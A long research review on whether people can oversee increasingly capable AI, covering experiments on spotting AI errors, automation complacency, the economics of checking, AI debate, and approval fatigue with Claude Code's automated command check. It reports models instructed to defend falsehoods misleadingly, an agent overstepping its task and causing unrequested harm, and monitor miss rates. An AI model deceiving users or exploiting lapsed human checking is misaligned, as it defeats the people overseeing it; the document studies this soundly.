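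These students arguably made a reasonable choice in trusting an adviser with four right answers out of four over their own certainty, even though the adviser turned out to be wrong. The questions were so deceptive that when students gave an answer with at least 90% confidence, they were wrong 45% of the time. The same argument does not justify the 61% in experiment 1 who followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times in a row.

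The students picked up some signs of error. In experiment 3's conversations without feedback, the adviser won disagreements on the first four questions 81% of the time when it argued for a right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. Yet those who had resisted false claims were no more sceptical of the adviser on the fifth question. They seem to have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

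This sensitivity to the truth depended on how confident people already were. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a true answer had an advantage over a false one of only about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own view, but about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. People who said they knew a subject well resisted no better than others, while those who said they enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better.

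### High trust from the start

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Adults recruited online discussed questions with either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers told both the AI and the human advisers which answer to defend. Everyone got feedback. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time.

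A good record helped the AI but had no clear effect for human advisers. The AI won 90% of disagreements after four right answers and 55% after being right half the time. Human advisers won 51% and 45%, respectively. They often gave poor reasons even for correct answers, which may have offset the credit they earned for being right.

People trusted the AI from the start, siding with it in 83% of disagreements on the first question, whereas Muir had expected trust in machines to build up from experience of their behaviour. After the AI had given four right answers, people sided with it 90% of the time, but this increase was not statistically significant. A fairer comparison, which balanced true and false answers, did find an increase, from 74% to 90%. Even so, most of the trust was there before the AI had any record, and only visible failures reduced it.

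People who lost trust also did not learn what had gone wrong. Students who met the always-wrong adviser in experiment 1 thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. A user who mistakes a deliberately misleading system for a careless one may keep consulting it on questions where they think it is competent.

These experiments probably overstate how often an ordinary chatbot misleads people, because a chatbot that makes a mistake has not usually been instructed to defend it, and because participants earned nothing for accuracy. But the conversations lasted little more than a minute on average, and the experiments did not test the effects of months of use.

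### Surrender or sensible deference

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people choose whether to consult an AI. Their three experiments collected 9,593 answers from 1,372 people to puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants had a ChatGPT window beside each puzzle, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

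In the first experiment, people without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access consulted it on about half the puzzles. They solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of about 14. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

In the second experiment, participants who regularly used the AI solved 12% of the puzzles it got wrong when they had 30 seconds per puzzle, compared with 20% when they had unlimited time. In the third, some participants were paid for each right answer and told immediately whether they were right. These participants overrode the AI more often.

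| | Wrong answers overridden (h) | Right answers overridden (f) | Ratio | Overriding helps if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No payment or feedback** | 20.0% | 12.4% | 1.6 | 62% |
| **Payment and feedback** | 42.3% | 7.8% | 5.4 | 84% |

The last column applies the override condition, which overstates the benefit of overriding because people who reject a wrong answer sometimes replace it with another wrong one. Payment and feedback together made people much more discerning, though the experiment can't separate their effects. But even the group that received both would have lowered the accuracy of a system that was right 90% of the time.

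Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with offloading, in which someone hands over part of a problem but keeps thinking about it. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it in 73% of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender, and overrode it with the right answer in 20%, which they counted as offloading. In the remaining 7%, people rejected the AI's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

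This scoring uses people's answers to infer how they thought. Someone who worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, as does someone who had good reason to expect ChatGPT to be right. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

Participants may also have had good reason to keep following ChatGPT after feedback. Suppose a woman has previously seen ChatGPT try 20 similar puzzles and solve 19. In the experiment she sees it get three right and three wrong. Its record is now 22 out of 26, or 85%, while participants with payment and feedback solved 64% unaided. It would be sensible for her to keep following it, since she doesn't know that the experimenters rigged it.

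The best evidence that people surrendered their judgment is how easily they could have checked the answers. If a ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1 more, the total is $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the problem. A person who defers sensibly would make this five-second check, at least when money depends on the answer. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, which also suggests that careful thought could expose the errors.

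Another explanation is that the AI's arguments persuade people. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some conversations with a message that only stated the AI's answer. After four failures that the students knew about, 6% of them were won over by the message, compared with 21% by the conversation. Someone persuaded by an argument, even a bad one, is still thinking.

The results show that people miss many errors they could have caught, but not whether they have stopped reasoning or are deferring sensibly to the AI. To find out, an experimenter could tell participants how accurate the AI is and record whether they check its answers. People who were deferring sensibly would check much more often after learning that it was right only half the time.

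Whether people notice an AI's errors may depend on their general attitude to AI as well as on evidence about its accuracy. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether faces were real or AI-generated, with guidance that was right half the time. Among those who believed the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. When people believed it came from humans, those who trusted other people more did no worse. The first result is a correlation, so something else about people with positive attitudes to AI might explain it.

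### Overestimating one's own results

People who miss an AI's errors also tend to think they have done well. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test. They scored about 13, roughly three more than earlier test-takers without AI, but believed they had scored about 17. ChatGPT alone scored higher than the people using it.

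Participants still overestimated their scores in a second study of 452 people, in which the researchers paid a bonus for guessing them correctly. Without AI, the weakest participants overrated themselves most, as psychologists usually find, but with AI, strong and weak participants overrated themselves by similar amounts. Participants who knew more about AI in general were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

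People use their confidence to decide when to recheck an answer, but participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues were highly confident whether their answers were right or wrong. Jones and colleagues found something similar in their first experiment, where students' confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. However, Fernandes and colleagues required participants to use ChatGPT on every question, and people who can choose when to use it may judge themselves more accurately.

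### The same experts delegating and taking advice

The trivia tournament run by Gor and colleagues gives a more favourable picture. Its 23 players were experienced, worked in teams and cared about winning. They made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer and 387 about whether to let an AI buzz in unsupervised.

Teams working with two AIs kept 98% of their right first answers. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% if they had always picked the better of their two AIs. Teams sometimes also used the AIs' suggestions to reach a right answer that nobody had proposed. When the two AIs disagreed, teams got better with practice at picking the right one, from 27% of the time early on to 75% later.

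Teams were worse at delegating. Many decisions to mute an AI came too late, and 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average, apparently because the AI had made a few early mistakes. Teams could judge an answer by comparing it with what they knew and reading the AI's reasons, but they had only a short record to go on when deciding whether to mute.

The players used unreliable cues to decide whether to adopt an AI's answer. When one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team rejected the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. Explanations that quoted the question persuaded players, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right. When humans and AIs disagreed, the AIs' stated confidence was little better than chance at predicting who was right. Better confidence displays might reduce this problem.

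The tournament's designers also wrote questions to expose AI's known weaknesses, and players could see whether an AI that buzzed in was right. The results therefore show what knowledgeable people can do when their strengths differ from the AI's and they get prompt feedback. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness doesn't have that knowledge or get that feedback.

### Why better systems are harder to catch

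As a system improves, its errors become rarer, and users have fewer chances to learn what they look like. If the system is right 80% of the time, someone who checks answers at random has a better than even chance of finding an error within 4 checks. At 95% accuracy this takes 14 checks, and at 99% it takes 69, even if the person stays just as vigilant.

The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first three experiments and the newer GPT-5 in the fourth. On the questions common to both, GPT-4.5 gave up its position in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a falsehood, while GPT-5 never did. GPT-5 also made misleading statements more often when defending a falsehood, in 84% of conversations compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. Even the researchers had trouble agreeing on which statements were misleading. The comparison covers only two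 models, both instructed to deceive, so it is weak evidence that errors become harder to recognise as models improve.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who questioned a language model outperformed both the model and unaided people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people did worse when they went beyond a single exchange with the model. Many had probably answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That works only while people know things the model doesn't, which is another advantage they may be losing.

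Checking also takes more effort, and it may backfire when amateurs do it. In another study, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the questions online. The research made people more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Advice from GPT-4 on how to do the research did not prevent this.

More capable models make errors harder to detect, but they might also help people detect them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Saunders and colleagues, who found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are also better at criticising answers. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four games, including debate, in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Oversight succeeded less often in all four as the stronger system improved, and for a given gap in ability it succeeded most often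 in debate.

### Judging with the help of debate

In AI debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that lies will be easier to expose than to defend, which would let the judge reach the truth without being able to work it out alone. Jones and colleagues found that people who knew little about a question found a single adviser almost as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. An opponent might help these people by raising objections they would not have thought of.

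Recchia and colleagues ran a simple test of this with 192 people and GPT-3.5, an older model. Each person answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on exactly three of the four. People got 55% right on their own and 71% after questioning the model, below the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers.

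Their answers imply that they rejected about 38% of the model's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they needed to be more than three times as likely to improve on the model. They also often relied on the model's inconsistency. In 20 of the 72 cases where they were right and the model's original answer was wrong, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In most of the others, people had noticed contradictions in what it said or pieced the answer together from several questions. A more consistent model would give people fewer such chances to find the right answer.

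Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the rest when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. Their stated probabilities were also less accurate. Seeing both sides made them less inclined to follow the model, even when it was right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, staged fuller debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology. The 507 human judges were not experts in these topics, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small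 enough to be due to chance.

Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, so confidence was more informative than in Fernandes and colleagues' study. Debate may therefore help people judge whether their answer is right, as well as help them find it.

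The gain is real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Language models weaker than the debaters answered the same questions correctly 85% to 93% of the time without reading any debate, so anyone who trusted one of those models would have done much better by copying its answers. Debate is meant for cases where people have no model they can trust, and even a modest gain could be useful there.

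Debate helps more on some topics than on others. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges reached 70.1% accuracy on claims about COVID-19 after a debate. Language models imitating people with various backgrounds and beliefs did better as judges, reaching 78.5%. But in Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate, perhaps because many had little room to improve.

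### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies followed the same people as the AI improved. A study that did could have 300 people each work with three models that are right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time on a set of two-choice questions. Under the override condition, people would need ratios of h to f above 2.3, 5.7 and 19 to improve on the three models. If people's ratios rose that fast, perhaps because better models made stranger mistakes or gave clearer reasons, combining their judgment with the model's would remain worthwhile. If the ratios stayed near the 2 or so implied by Recchia and colleagues' data, people would do better to accept every answer from all three models.

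A test of whether people can spot models' errors should use errors the models make on their own. Shaw and Nave's AI was wrong half the time, and its wrong answers were always the tempting ones, which made its errors easy to study but unlike those of a good system. But good systems make few errors. With 40 questions each, participants would see only two wrong answers each from the best model, or 600 in all. That is enough to estimate how well the group catches errors, but not to identify the individuals who are good at it.

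The researchers would also need questions whose answers they know but participants cannot easily check, such as old medical cases that a later biopsy resolved. Only some participants would learn the answers as they went along, and some would read a debate before deciding. Repeating the test every year with the same people and newer models would show whether participants were learning to catch errors as fast as the errors were becoming harder to find.

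## Do people keep checking a system that is almost always right?

People in the experiments on spotting errors were asked to judge an AI's answer, but in ordinary work many errors get through because nobody checks the AI's answers. A nurse who would recognise a tenfold overdose at once will not catch one if she has stopped reading the doses that a computer fills in. This is complacency, and more medical knowledge would not fix it.

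To find out whether people missed a fault because they were complacent or because they couldn't detect it, researchers can give them the same kind of fault under conditions that make them look. If they catch it then, they were already able to detect it.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used a simple flight simulator to compare how people monitor automation with constant and varying reliability. Forty people spent four 30-minute sessions steering by hand and managing fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some of them, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

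After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They could evidently recognise failures but missed them when steering and fuel also needed their attention. Consistency seems to have mattered as well as high reliability, because some of the people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor.

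In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

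Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Skitka calls these misses errors of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. The omissions are clearer evidence of complacency, because a student who followed a wrong instruction might have looked at the gauge and believed the aid instead.

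| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Events on which the aid was right** (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| **Events on which the aid failed** (12) | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| **All events** (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses on events where it worked and about six fewer where it failed, so they did better overall. Anyone who judged the aid only by total score would recommend it, and would be right unless the 12 failures were much more serious than the other events.

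Students who used the aid guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. By the standard of calibrated trust, they trusted it too little, yet they still stopped watching the gauges closely, so overestimating the aid does not explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. The aid's users also followed the moving target no better than students without it, so it is not clear that they put the attention they saved to good use.

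In a second experiment with 144 students, working in pairs reduced neither kind of error. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help either. Students taught about both kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The pairs shared one display and one set of responses, so two people checking separately, as the AI Act requires for some face identification, might still do better than one.

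### Higher degrees of automation

Other experiments vary how much of a task the machine does. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them and found that more automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked, but worsen it after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The average rank correlations between the degree of automation and performance were +0.51 and −0.34, on a scale from +1, if every step towards more automation improves performance, to −1, if every step worsens it. The contrast was sharper in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do (+0.68 and −0.90), though the −0.90 comes from only two experiments.

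These were complete breakdowns, so they mainly test whether people are ready to take over. How well people understood what was happening is a closer measure of whether they kept checking. Understanding tended to fall as automation increased, with an average correlation of −0.29, but four of the 11 experiments found no effect and two found the opposite.

Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the 18 experiments do not support applying the results to complex work, because complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones. Most of the participants were students. Research on partly automated cars is mixed. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found that drivers looked away from the road more often when the automation was on, while others did not. Its own analysis of 41 studies found no significant difference in mental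 workload between partly automated and manual driving.

### Recruiters with a better system

If reliability reduces checking, a better system could in principle lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software job. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, and told the recruiters to judge only that ability, so every decision had a right answer.

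The recruiters received recommendations from a system that was always right, right about 85% of the time, or right about 75% of the time, or they received no recommendations. Those with a system knew how accurate it was. The recruiters first judged four applications alone and eight with the system, learning the right answer each time. They then judged 32 without feedback. Dell'Acqua paid their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

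Recruiters with the 85% system were less accurate than those with the 75% system. They also spent less time on each application, put less effort into finding information, and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model of a rational recruiter. Suppose the recruiter gains 1 from a right decision and loses 0.1 by reading an application carefully, which always gives the right answer. If the system has an 85% chance of being right about each application, the recruiter does better by reading (1 − 0.1 = 0.9) than by copying the system's answer (0.85), and gets every decision right. If the chance is 92%, copying is better (0.92). The recruiter is then better off than with the weaker system, but 8% of the firm's decisions are wrong. As the system approaches perfection, the firm's decisions improve again.

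The model exaggerates what the firm loses, because real recruiters misjudge some applications however carefully they read. Complacency also cannot explain all the errors in the experiment, since recruiters with the perfect system could go wrong only by overriding it. The results came mainly from more experienced recruiters, whose habit of thinking for themselves helped with the 75% system but did harm with the perfect one.

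*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's popular account of the experiment, in which recruiters with the better AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". The recruiters worked for an hour, which is too short to show that anyone lost skill. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter who skips the reading is using their time optimally.

### When a check stops being worth its cost

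The same reasoning gives a general rule for checking. Let a be the system's accuracy. A check pays for itself only if

(1 − a) × detection rate × loss > cost of the check

where the detection rate is the chance that a check finds an error that is there, and the loss is the harm from an error that gets through. If the loss is 1,000, the detection rate is 0.5 and a check costs 10, checking stops paying once the error rate falls below 2%. The table shows what happens around that point if someone follows the rule exactly.

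| System's error rate | Average benefit of a check | Does the person check? | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | Yes | 5% |
| 2.2% | 11 | Yes | 1.1% |
| 1.8% | 9 | No | 1.8% |
| 1% | 5 | No | 1% |

When the system's error rate falls from 2.2% to 1.8%, the number of errors that get through rises by more than half. The error rate has to fall to about 1.1% before as few errors get through as before. Someone who looked only at accidents might wrongly conclude that the system had become worse or that the person had become careless.

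The rule also shows which of a very good system's tasks are still worth checking. If an error would lose 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, a check is still worthwhile at an error rate of one in 50,000. Faster checks also remain worthwhile at lower error rates, so a clear summary of what a system is about to do may keep people checking it for longer.

The rule leaves out that people learn a system's error rate partly by checking. Someone who never checks would not notice that a system had deteriorated from 1% errors to 5%. Occasional checks can reveal the change, but slowly. At the 5% rate, a person who checks one answer a day and catches half of the errors in those answers would take 40 days on average to find the first error.

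Incentives explain why a sensible person would check a reliable system less, but some people also skip checks that are plainly worth making. Many of the people in Shaw and Nave's experiments accepted wrong answers that a quick check would have exposed, even when money was at stake.

### Where the worker and the institution want different things

The person who spends time checking an AI's work may not be the one who loses most from an error. A junior lawyer who checks every citation in an AI's draft gives up an evening, while the firm bears most of the loss if a false citation reaches a court. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest without assuming any bias or mistaken beliefs.

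In their model, a worker decides whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and how much effort to spend verifying the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. The chance that a delegated task ends well is

AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × detection rate × worker's accuracy

The worker weighs the benefit of checking against their own effort. The institution usually gains more than the worker from success and loses more from failure, and it may bear only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

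The table applies the model to a worker who is right 75% of the time. It uses Huang and colleagues' illustrative values. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. The effort of doing the task by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 1, and so does the effort of the most thorough check, which finds half of the AI's errors. The institution bears 30% of the reduction from the worker's effort.

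| AI's accuracy | Share of errors found if the worker chooses | Share of errors found if the institution chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 41% | 50% |
| 80% | 27% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% | 50% |
| 95% | 0% | 44% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% |

The worker stops checking once the AI is right about 89.5% of the time, but the institution would want some checking until it is right about 98.4% of the time. Between those points, the worker is being rational in not checking, though the institution has reason to complain. Above 98.4%, both prefer to leave the AI unchecked.

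A more accurate AI can even leave an institution worse off. Suppose another worker has the same costs and accuracy but is very poor at finding an AI's errors. If the AI is right 65% of the time, this worker does the task by hand, and the institution's net benefit is 7.2. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker delegates the task to save effort, and the net benefit falls to 6.2. In the basic model, this loss occurs only while the AI is less accurate than the worker. An unchecked AI that outperforms the worker still leaves the institution better off than it was without AI, though not as well off as it could be.

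Institutions can respond by rewarding verification. Huang and colleagues find that this makes workers more willing to check, but the institution has to observe the checking to reward it. A log of approvals shows only that someone clicked a button. Clicking takes far less effort than reading, so workers rewarded for approvals might click without reading.

To show how real data could supply the model's values, Huang and colleagues used records of a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 44.7% completely right alone and 39.5% with the AI, and took about a third less time with it. The AI got 36.8% right by itself. The model's equation implies that the clinician found only about 9% of the AI's errors. The gap between 36.8% and 39.5% is only one case, so the example illustrates the method but provides little evidence about clinicians.

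### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, originally asked for the user's approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Many users choose to see fewer approval requests. In Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

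Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test of attention. A research firm gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through the session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that uses a language model to judge each command blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

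The automated check stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that it had allowed. Adding every tester's judgement to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with their overall rate of 13.6%.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 requests. Each tester met only one such command, so these figures compare different people, but the drop is what we would expect if testers grew complacent. The later commands were no harder to recognise, since the automated check performed equally well throughout.

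Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, presented these figures to justify a change that lets the agent run longer without interruption. Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands and built the automated check. An earlier version of that check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic conceded that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

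The testers also had little reason to care, because they were not working in their own codebases and would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Their loss in the checking rule was therefore close to zero, too small to justify even a very quick check. Developers protecting their own work might do much better, or they might do worse, because no evaluator is watching them and few of the commands they see are as obviously dangerous as the planted ones.

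### Lapsed attention or a different way of checking

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. Users approved 97% of individual requests in its later figures, but a perfectly attentive user would do the same if 97% were acceptable. The rate is evidence of inattention only when combined with evidence such as the testers' results.

On a more favourable reading, experienced users have moved their attention from individual steps to the direction and results of the work. They approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often. According to Anthropic, users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its single requests. Reading a one-page plan can prevent hours of misdirected work, whereas most single commands have little consequence.

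Checking every command an AI system asks to run might be a good use of time, depending on the harm it prevents. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, reading each one properly takes ten seconds, and a careful reader recognises half of the dangerous ones. The reader would spend about 56 hours for each dangerous command caught. That time would be well spent if the command would have destroyed a company's customer records, but not if it would only have spoiled a morning's work.

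The figures on interruptions and plans are weaker evidence of checking than they first appear. A user who approves every step in advance can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so the rise in automatic approval may itself explain some of the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent needs more correction. And people may reject a plan because they prefer another design, which shows that they read it but not that they would notice a danger in it.

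Watching results also works only for mistakes that show up in the results and can be undone. A developer who reviews the code can reject a bad change because version control keeps the old copy, but a later review can't make a password secret again once the agent has published it. Both readings may therefore be right about a developer who checks the code well but has stopped guarding against irreversible mistakes.

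Anthropic compared two groups of sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved each action and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This fits the testers' results, but the evidence is limited. Users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each, and a language model graded the harm.

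In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Users who no longer make the routine decisions are therefore called in when something may have gone wrong, which is the arrangement Bainbridge warned about. The automated check is also usually right, so users may stop paying attention to what it allows.

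### Testing developers in their own work

A field trial could distinguish between the two readings. Developers would first agree to a trial lasting several months, in which the agent would occasionally ask permission, without warning, for harmful-looking commands that it could not actually run. The researchers would randomly vary how often these appeared, from one in every 50 requests to one in 2,000, and whether the apparent harm was reversible. They would also plant visible but harmless mistakes in finished work to see whether people who had stopped reading commands still checked the results.

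If users have sensibly changed how they check, they will approve many of the reversible commands, stop most of the irreversible ones, and find the mistakes in the finished work. If their attention has lapsed, they will miss all three kinds of planted fault more often as the faults become rarer, even when the possible loss is large. Recording whether people opened a command's details before approving it would show whether they misjudged it or didn't look.

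The trial would have to be large, because the rarest faults matter most for a system that is almost always right. A developer who sees 100 requests a day would see a fault that occurs once in 2,000 requests about once every 20 working days. A thousand developers would see 3,000 of these faults in 60 working days, enough to compare reversible with irreversible commands and early weeks with late ones. Some groups should also receive a bonus for each planted fault they catch. If the bonus restored most of the checking, the effort of checking would be the main problem, and institutions could decide how much checking was worth to them. If people still missed the faults, paying them to check would not make them reliable monitors.

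## Does a human decision-maker help when the machine is stronger?

To find out whether people improve a stronger system's results or make them worse, an experiment has to measure the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many experiments don't test the AI alone. They can show augmentation, meaning that people do better with the AI than without it, but not whether people improve on what the AI would have achieved alone.

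### The average of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

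On average across experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54), but it outperformed both when the people were better (g = 0.46).

The analysis illustrates this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people advice from an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks.

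| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Classifying pictures of birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they analysed, so the results depended heavily on this judgement. When the task was to spot fake reviews, people would have had to reject the AI's wrong verdicts at more than 2.7 times the rate of its right ones to improve on its accuracy. They were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews themselves, so they had little basis for telling which verdicts were wrong.

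The average is a poor guide to any particular use of AI, because nearly 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. On open-ended tasks, such as writing or making images, humans and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (g = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

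The experiments may also have given people too little opportunity to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 questions and no practice. Only ten of the papers included feedback that told participants the right answers. Complementarity averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, the averages were further apart, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

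None of these studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the ones that offered it may have differed in other ways. But the pattern fits Shaw and Nave's results with puzzles, where people who received both payment and feedback overrode the AI much more selectively.

### The same comparison with generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were simple classifiers. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor covering generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone (g = −0.35).

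The second figure is based on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because the others did not test the AI by itself. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. The studies had to be peer-reviewed, which takes time, so many of them probably tested models that companies have since replaced.

AI helped people most on tasks where the AI alone was stronger, but people can also fall further short of the AI's own score on those tasks. Suppose people who would score 60 alone always close three-quarters of the gap between themselves and the AI. With an AI that scores 70 they reach 67.5, and with an AI that scores 90 they reach 82.5. The better AI triples their gain, from 7.5 points to 22.5, but also triples their shortfall, from 2.5 to 7.5. A company that measured only the gain would conclude that its staff and the AI were working together better.

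Combinations also did better, on both measures, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports dividing the work, but researchers may have divided it mainly on tasks that split easily. The analysis examined each factor separately, so it cannot show which one caused the improvement. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, and their average benefit (g = 0.22) could have been due to chance.

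Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude from this literature that people should move towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing systems. Specifying a task draws on people's knowledge of what they want. Verification is harder to recommend because it means checking a better performer's decisions, which Bainbridge called impossible.

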